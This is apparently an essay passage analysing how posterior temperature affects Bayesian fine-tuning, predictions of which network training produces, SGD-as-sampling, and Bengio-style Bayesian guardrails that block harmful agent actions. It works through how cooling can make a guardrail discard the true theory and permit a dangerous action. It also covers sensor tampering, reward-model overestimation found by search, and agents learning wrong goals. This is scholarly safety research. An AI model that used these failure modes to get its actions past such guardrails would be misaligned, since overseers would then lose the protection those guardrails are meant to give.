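Most Bayesian fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, the product of two narrow matrices. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) notes that ordinary LoRA gives a single estimate of this correction and no measure of uncertainty. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around that estimate after training. BLoB learns a variance for each entry of one matrix during training. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this requires 1.4 times as many trainable parameters.

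Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, learn variances for both matrices. They minimise the average training loss plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, with a weight of $1/(n\beta)$ on the divergence. Ordinary Bayes would set $n\beta$ to the number of training examples. They used much larger values:

| Task | Effective number of examples $n\beta$ |
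|---|---|
| Three smaller multiple-choice datasets | 500,000 |
| Three larger question-answering datasets | 1,000,000 |
| GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks | 5,000,000 |
| Mathematics problems and code generation | 10,000,000 |

For a dataset of 5,000 questions, an $n\beta$ of 1,000,000 means a temperature of 0.005. Cong and colleagues chose the values for the six question-answering datasets empirically. They mention that colder posteriors can make training more stable, a practical reason unrelated to how uncertain the weights are.

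They also changed the temperature after training by keeping the posterior mean fixed and dividing all the variances by the same factor. They did this with a Llama model with three billion weights, which they fine-tuned on general science questions and tested on college-level questions in five subjects.

| Variance relative to the trained posterior | Accuracy | Calibration error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
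| 1 | 41.8% | 12.0% | 1.27 |
| 1/2 | 42.3% | 13.4% | 1.28 |
| 1/5 | 42.9% | 12.1% | 1.28 |
| 1/10 | 42.8% | 11.9% | 1.28 |
| 0 (mean only) | 42.4% | 13.1% | 1.29 |

Cong and colleagues conclude that a lower temperature can improve accuracy without harming calibration. The accuracy gain of about one point is small, since the standard errors for individual subjects are often larger. The more important result for uncertainty is that all the measures changed very little. Dividing the variances by ten makes every standard deviation 3.2 times smaller, enough to make many thresholds on standard deviations ineffective, but the calibration error changed by only 0.1 points. Even the posterior in the first row is very cold, so the experiment does not show what would happen near $T = 1$.

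Their method also sets the 10% of adapter weights with the largest posterior variance to zero. This improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, but the sampled networks can no longer differ in those weights. Like cooling, zeroing these weights can improve an average over test questions while removing a possible source of warnings.

### Temperatures tuned on ordinary data

Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature on validation data. This is sensible for getting good average predictions on similar data, the only kind on which they tested their methods. But validation loss is an average, so it can favour a temperature that makes predictions much worse on rare inputs.

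Suppose cooling lowers the loss by 0.01 on ordinary inputs but raises it by 5 on one input in 10,000. The average loss still falls by about 0.0095, so tuning selects the colder posterior. A validation set of 1,000 examples would have a 90% chance of containing none of the rare inputs, in which case the validation loss would not reflect the harm.

Validation data sometimes gives no basis for choosing between temperatures, as with the clean images in the MNIST experiment. In that experiment, the colder posterior did better on the noisy images, so a warmer posterior is not always safer.

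There may also be no single temperature that corrects the uncertainty for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier mean-field regression example with 1,024 weights, tuning the temperature on familiar inputs would make the variance on unfamiliar ones about a hundred times too small.

Adding unusual examples to the validation set helps with the kinds of input that researchers anticipate, but it gives no guarantee against an adversary who looks for inputs the set does not cover. A search can also make it likely that a rare failure is found. If one answer in a thousand combines a badly overestimated reward with a small stated deviation, a search over 1,000 independent answers has a 63% chance of including at least one such answer.

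Training a language model against a reward model is also a search for high-scoring answers, even without an attacker. With the cautious rule, training favours answers with a high value of $m - k\sqrt{T}\,s$, where $m$ is the mean reward and $s$ is its standard deviation at $T = 1$. As $T$ falls, the penalty shrinks and training increasingly favours a high mean alone, even where the reward model has little data. The validation comparisons usually contain answers from earlier models, so a temperature that gives the right amount of caution for those answers may give far too little for the ones the new model learns to write.

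## Bayesian arguments about what training will produce

Two networks can do equally well on the training data and in every test their developers run, yet behave differently in new situations. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use the Bayesian posterior to reason about which one training will find. They conclude that training may produce the wrong network even if the data specify the right behaviour perfectly.

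They compare two regions of weight space. One contains the intended solution, which fits the data best but has to encode many rules and exceptions. The other contains a shortcut that is simpler and slightly less accurate. By the free-energy formula, the posterior at $\beta = 1$ trades accuracy against the complexity $\lambda$:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{shortcut})}{P(\text{intended})} \approx \Delta\lambda \log n - n\,\Delta L.$$

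Here $\Delta\lambda$ is how much lower the shortcut's $\lambda$ is, and $\Delta L$ is how much higher its loss is. Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, the posterior puts more mass on the shortcut for small datasets and on the intended solution for large ones.

The formula does not imply that the simpler solution is bad. In the transformer study by Carroll and colleagues, the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one memorised. The safety conclusion also depends on the premise that human values are complicated and that simple heuristics satisfy most of the training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for this premise but offer no measurements to support it.

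### Two solutions at three temperatures

At other temperatures, $n\beta$ replaces $n$ in the formula. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.02 and $\lambda = 20$, solution B has a loss of 0.01 and $\lambda = 60$, and there are 50,000 training examples. The table gives each solution's advantage in nats, the unit of natural log odds.

| Temperature | A's advantage from simplicity | B's advantage from lower loss | Posterior prefers |
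|---|---|---|---|
| $\log n \approx 10.8$ | 337.5 | 46.2 | A by 291 |
| 1 | 432.8 | 500 | B by 67 |
| 0.1 | 524.9 | 5,000 | B by 4,475 |

Even a difference of 67 nats corresponds to odds of about $10^{29}$ to one. The preference switches at a temperature of about 1.17, so someone who assumed $T = 1$ and someone who assumed $T = 2$ would confidently predict different networks. If the two solutions had exactly the same loss, the posterior would favor A at all three temperatures, so the prediction is most robust when both solutions fit the training data equally well.

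These figures leave out constant terms, which can be large. Suppose the loss is quadratic, with A constraining 40 directions in weight space and B constraining 120. If the curvature is $h$ and the prior variance is $\sigma^2$, the penalty for each constrained direction is $\frac{1}{2}\log(n\beta h\sigma^2)$ nats, rather than $\frac{1}{2}\log(n\beta)$. With $h\sigma^2 = 10$ in every direction, B's 80 extra directions add another 92 nats to its penalty relative to A's, and A is favored by 25 nats at $T = 1$. With $h\sigma^2 = 0.01$, they reduce B's relative penalty by 184 nats, and B is favored by 251 nats at $T = 1$. Predicting which is favored at $T = 1$ therefore requires the curvature and prior variance as well as the losses and values of $\lambda$.

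The table applies when only the likelihood is tempered. Cooling the whole posterior also narrows the prior, which keeps the complexity penalty fixed. With $h\sigma^2 = 1$ and weight vectors of equal length, A's advantage from simplicity is 433 nats at every temperature. A is then favored by 387 nats at $T = \log n$, and B by 4,567 nats at $T = 0.1$.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the argument to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with the regret, the gap between an agent's average return and the best possible. The posterior over policies is proportional to $p(w)\,e^{-n\beta G_n(w)}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes and $G_n$ is the regret estimated from them. Many of these episodes come from earlier versions of the agent, so the estimate gives more weight to episodes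 that the policy under study would have been more likely to produce.

The result is the same trade-off, with a switch from a simple policy to a better but more complex one at some critical number of episodes. However, regret is not a negative log-likelihood, so $\beta = 1$ has no special status. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the critical number depends on the units of reward.

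The proof assumes that no episode can return more than the best expected return from its starting state, which excludes lucky outcomes. This assumption holds in a deterministic environment if the model contains an optimal policy. The plateaus at which an agent might get stuck with the wrong goal are those where the policy is not optimal. For these plateaus, the theorem needs a further condition that researchers must check case by case.

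The researchers trained a 15-layer convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an $11 \times 11$ grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. Training typically went through three stages. The researchers estimated $\lambda$ in 25 separately trained agents.

| Stage | What the agent does | Mean estimate of $\lambda$ (standard deviation) |
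|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 (6) |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Heads for the cheese wherever it is | 329 (85) |

An agent whose training stopped at the second stage would look competent when the cheese was in the corner but would pursue the wrong goal when it was elsewhere. Regret fell sharply at each transition while the estimate of $\lambda$ rose, as the theory predicts. During the final stage, the estimate slowly fell although the policy hardly changed.

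The researchers also varied how strongly the agent discounts later rewards. When it discounted them less, wandering reduced its return less, so the simple policy's regret was closer to the optimum. The theory predicts a later switch in this case, and agents did take longer to reach the second stage or skipped it. But a smaller difference in regret also weakens the gradient, so slow optimisation would explain the delay without appealing to a posterior. The experiment supports the order of the stages better than it supports the Bayesian explanation for them. The researchers call the precise relationship between this posterior and gradient descent an open challenge.

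### Whether gradient descent samples from a posterior

Ordinary training adds no deliberate noise, but each step uses a random batch of examples, so the gradients are noisy. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out where the weights end up if the learning rate stays constant. They made four assumptions:

1. The gradient noise is Gaussian.
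2. Its covariance is the same throughout the region that the weights visit.
3. The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.
4. The loss in that region is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction.

The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. Take a direction with curvature $h$, in which the gradient of a single example has variance $c$. With learning rate $\epsilon$ and batch size $m$, the variance of the weights is $\epsilon c/(2mh)$. A posterior at temperature $T$ would have variance $T/(nh)$, ignoring the prior. Setting these equal gives

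$$T = \frac{n\epsilon c}{2m}, \qquad n\beta = \frac{2m}{\epsilon c}.$$

With 50,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 128 and $c = 1$, the temperature is about 19.5 and the effective number of examples is 2,560. Momentum raises the temperature further, by a factor of ten if each step keeps 90% of the previous one.

The size of the dataset cancels out of $n\beta$. Ten times as much data at the same learning rate and batch size would raise the temperature tenfold and leave $n\beta$ at 2,560. In the two-solution example, such a sampler would favor A by about 288 nats regardless of the amount of data. The argument that enough data eventually makes the posterior favor the intended solution therefore does not apply to gradient descent at a fixed learning rate.

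Published formulas for this temperature differ partly in their units. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives a temperature proportional to $\epsilon/m$ for special cases such as equal noise in all directions. This temperature applies to the average loss, and multiplying it by $n$ gives the posterior's temperature. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* puts $n$ in the denominator, which does not match the paper's own noise covariance.

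A more serious problem is that $c$ usually differs between directions, so no single temperature describes the run. For a correct model near its true weights, the gradient noise is roughly proportional to the curvature, which gives steep directions a higher temperature than flat ones. With the settings above, a direction with $c = h = 1$ has a temperature of 19.5, and one with $c = h = 0.001$ has a temperature of 0.0195. Mandt and colleagues show that rescaling each step by the inverse of the noise covariance would restore the exact posterior. *Stochastic natural gradient descent draws posterior samples in function space* (2018) reaches a similar result for natural gradient descent, which rescales steps according to how much they change the predictions. With this method, the temperature is $n\epsilon/(2m)$ in every direction, and ensembles of its samples predicted best when the temperature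 was close to one.

Mandt and colleagues confirmed their predictions on linear and logistic regression. Neural networks violate the fourth assumption because their loss has no curvature in many directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that gradient descent can get stuck along these directions, whereas a Bayesian learner would not. In the free-energy argument, simple solutions are favored because the posterior spreads out over their flat directions, so they do not gain this advantage if the learner gets stuck.

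Other recent work raises further doubts about the sampling interpretation. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) notes that it depends on Gaussian noise and a stationary regime. But several studies found heavy-tailed noise, which can produce long jumps. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, concludes that training is "generally not well described as simple thermal relaxation".

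### Agreement with Bayesian sampling

The strongest evidence for the Bayesian view comes from comparing the functions that training finds, rather than the weights. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network a million times to tell even from odd handwritten digits. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network classified all of them correctly. They defined each trained network's function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which allows about $10^{30}$ different functions. They then estimated how often a Bayesian neural network would produce each function, using a Gaussian process that approximates very wide networks.

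The two sets of frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Training and Bayesian sampling produced 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. The average test error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The agreement also held for several other optimisers, for convolutional networks on clothing images and, less closely, for a text classifier. Batch size, learning rate and the choice of optimiser had smaller effects.

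This is good evidence that the architecture and the distribution of initial weights largely determine what training finds, but it cannot be used to infer the temperature. In the experiments with cross-entropy loss, the Bayesian calculation assigned a likelihood of one to functions that label all the training data correctly and zero to all others. Raising one or zero to a positive power does not change it, so this posterior is the same at every temperature. The comparison therefore resembles the equal-loss case, in which simplicity determines the outcome, and does not test how training trades loss against complexity.

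It also provides little evidence on the safety question, because two networks that agree on the 100 test images count as the same function even if they would behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Those differences separate an intended solution from a shortcut.

### What fixes the temperature of a training run

If the sampling account held, the learning rate, batch size, momentum and gradient noise would set the temperature. Most of these change during training. In the two-solution example, with batches of 128 and $c = 1$, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the effective number of examples from 2,560 to 256,000. The tempered posterior goes from favoring A by 288 nats to favoring B by about 2,060 nats, and the switch occurs at a learning rate of about 0.006.

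The weights may not be able to follow that change. Mandt and colleagues note that the time needed to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier. If the network reached A while the learning rate was high, it could still be there after B becomes more probable under the posterior. The relevant temperature would then be the last one at which the network could move between the solutions, not the one at the end of training.

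*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes a related problem. Training without noise, even indefinitely, can give a different result from letting a noisy sampler reach equilibrium and then reducing its noise to zero. The noise-free run can stay in the basin where it began, whereas a sampler at any positive temperature eventually leaves.

Mandt and colleagues also say that their assumptions often fail in the early search phase. If the network settles into a solution during that phase, their formula does not supply a temperature for predicting which one. A direct test would train many networks from different starting points with several learning rates and batch sizes, count how often each solution appears, and check whether a single temperature per setting predicts the counts. Without such a test, researchers can use the free energy to decide which failures to look for, but not to calculate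 the odds of a particular failure.

### Guardrails based on a posterior over theories

Another kind of safety proposal builds the posterior into the system. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the risk of harm is too high. The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories, each a complete probabilistic model of how the observations arise. Each theory gives every proposed action a probability of harm, and the guardrail relies on plausible but pessimistic theories instead of the average over theories.

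The key assumption is that the list of theories includes the true one and gives it a prior probability $P^*$ above zero. If the observations are also independent draws from one distribution, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable. From then on, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm gives a harm estimate at least as high as the true risk.

The other guarantee also covers observations that depend on one another. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta P^*$. The guardrail keeps a list of theories, each with a probability at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. When the bound holds and $\alpha$ is below $\delta P^*$, the true theory stays on the list, so the highest harm estimate on the list is at least the true risk.

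Bengio and colleagues do not consider tempering, but their proof shows what it would change. Let $p_j(D)$ be the probability that theory $j$ gives to the observations so far, and mark the true theory with a star. When only the likelihood is tempered,

$$\frac{1}{P_\beta(* \mid D)} = \sum_j \frac{P_j}{P^*}\left(\frac{p_j(D)}{p_*(D)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The proof requires that this quantity not grow on average. Each new observation multiplies the ratio for theory $j$ by a random factor whose average under the true theory is at most one. Raising the factor to a power $\beta$ below one keeps its average at or below one, so the guarantee holds with the same $\delta P^*$ at any temperature above one. If $\beta$ is above one, the average can exceed one and the proof fails.

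Suppose two theories start out equally probable, and an action is dangerous under the true theory but safe under the wrong one. By chance, the observations are 20 times as probable under the wrong theory, which happens at some point in at most one run in 20. The true theory then has a posterior probability of 4.8% at $T = 1$ and 43% at $T = 10$, so a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.01$ keeps it and blocks the action at both temperatures. At $T = 0.1$, its posterior probability is about $10^{-13}$, and the guardrail allows the action. At that temperature, the guardrail would drop the true theory as soon as the observations were 1.6 times as probable under the wrong one.

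Cooling can also make the failure certain. Suppose the truth is a fair coin, with prior probability one half. For each sequence of $k \geq 1$ flips, another theory predicts that sequence and then a fair coin, with prior probability $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 4^{-k}$. At $T = 1$, the probability of the true theory stays at one half however the flips land. At $T = 0.1$, it falls to about $4 \times 10^{-25}$ after ten flips, because some theory always predicted those flips.

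The guarantee for independent observations is less sensitive to temperature. With a finite list of theories, the true one eventually has the highest posterior probability at any fixed temperature, though raising the temperature can delay this if its prior is low. Suppose the true theory's prior is a thousandth of a rival's and each observation favours it by 0.01 nats on average. Its posterior probability overtakes the rival's after about 690 observations at $T = 1$ and 6,900 at $T = 10$.

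Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated agent choosing among ten actions, some of which could trigger an explosion. With $\alpha$ close to one, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent, while an $\alpha$ close to zero made it reject almost every action. Cooling the posterior has an effect similar to raising $\alpha$, since both remove less probable theories from the list. The simulation computed the posterior exactly and always included the true theory, so it did not test what happens when either condition fails.

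They also suggest sampling theories at a low temperature to find a cautious one quickly. This is compatible with the guarantee if the system uses these samples only to search and then checks the candidates against the posterior at $T = 1$.

### When the true theory is missing

Tempering cannot give weight to a theory that the prior leaves out. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes a prior that includes a correct hypothesis, or at least the best one a human could conceive, but the harm bounds require the correct one. If the best available theory misses a danger, the posterior can put nearly all its weight on that theory and still underestimate the risk.

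Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the posterior never settles. The true coin is fair, but the prior allows only two theories, which are biased equally in opposite directions. If the theories put the probability of heads at 90% and 10%, then 55 heads in 100 flips give odds of about 3.5 billion to one for the first theory. At $T = 10$ the odds are only nine to one. Raising the temperature makes the system less overconfident for a while, but with enough flips the odds still swing between strongly favoring one theory and strongly favoring the other.

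Warming the posterior can sometimes preserve a weaker guarantee. Grünwald and van Ommen's condition for a misspecified model also requires that likelihood ratios not grow on average, but the ratios compare theories with the best available one instead of the true one. If the posterior is warm enough to meet this condition at every observation, the best theory stays on the guardrail's list. The bound then limits the risk that theory predicts, which may differ from the real risk.

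The correct theory can also be among the candidates but indistinguishable from a rival. Suppose one theory correctly predicts when harm occurs and another predicts only when a sensor records harm. Until someone tampers with the sensor, both predict the same observations, so the data do not change the ratio of their probabilities. Tempering the likelihood does not change this ratio either, but cooling the whole posterior does. If the correct theory starts out ten times less probable, cooling to $T = 0.1$ makes it ten billion times less probable, and the guardrail may discard it before any tampering occurs.

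Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computation, even without more data, would bring the estimates closer to the true posterior. This reduces approximation error, but it does not correct a bad prior, a wrong likelihood or a badly chosen temperature, because in those cases the estimates converge on the wrong distribution.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

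Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, combine a posterior over facts about the world with an argument about what training will produce. They propose a system that answers questions by approximating a Bayesian posterior, and whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind a guardrail would still cause too much harm. The probability that training produces one is at most

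$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

They define these terms by grouping predictors with similar training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, when the weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits the factor by which training can increase that share. They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because nothing in training rewards those errors. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were $10^{-12}$, a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of 1,000 would give a bound of one in a billion, but a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of $10^{12}$ would give a bound of 1, which offers no protection.

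This bound depends less on the temperature of training than the free-energy argument does. If training sampled from a likelihood-tempered posterior whose prior was the initial distribution, predictors with the same loss would keep their relative probabilities at every temperature, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be one. The risk comes from differences between gradient descent and such a sampler. For instance, a preference for flat regions could favour dangerous predictors over harmless ones with the same loss. The argument that nothing rewards danger makes this less likely but does not give a number for $C_{\text{bad}}$.

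The temperature of the target posterior still matters because the theorem measures harm using the posterior that the predictor is meant to approximate, not actual outcomes. The paper treats whether that posterior accounts for the relevant hazards as a separate question. If developers cooled the target because it scored better on ordinary questions, the target could assign almost no probability to a rare hazard, and a predictor that matched it perfectly would then count as safe under the theorem.
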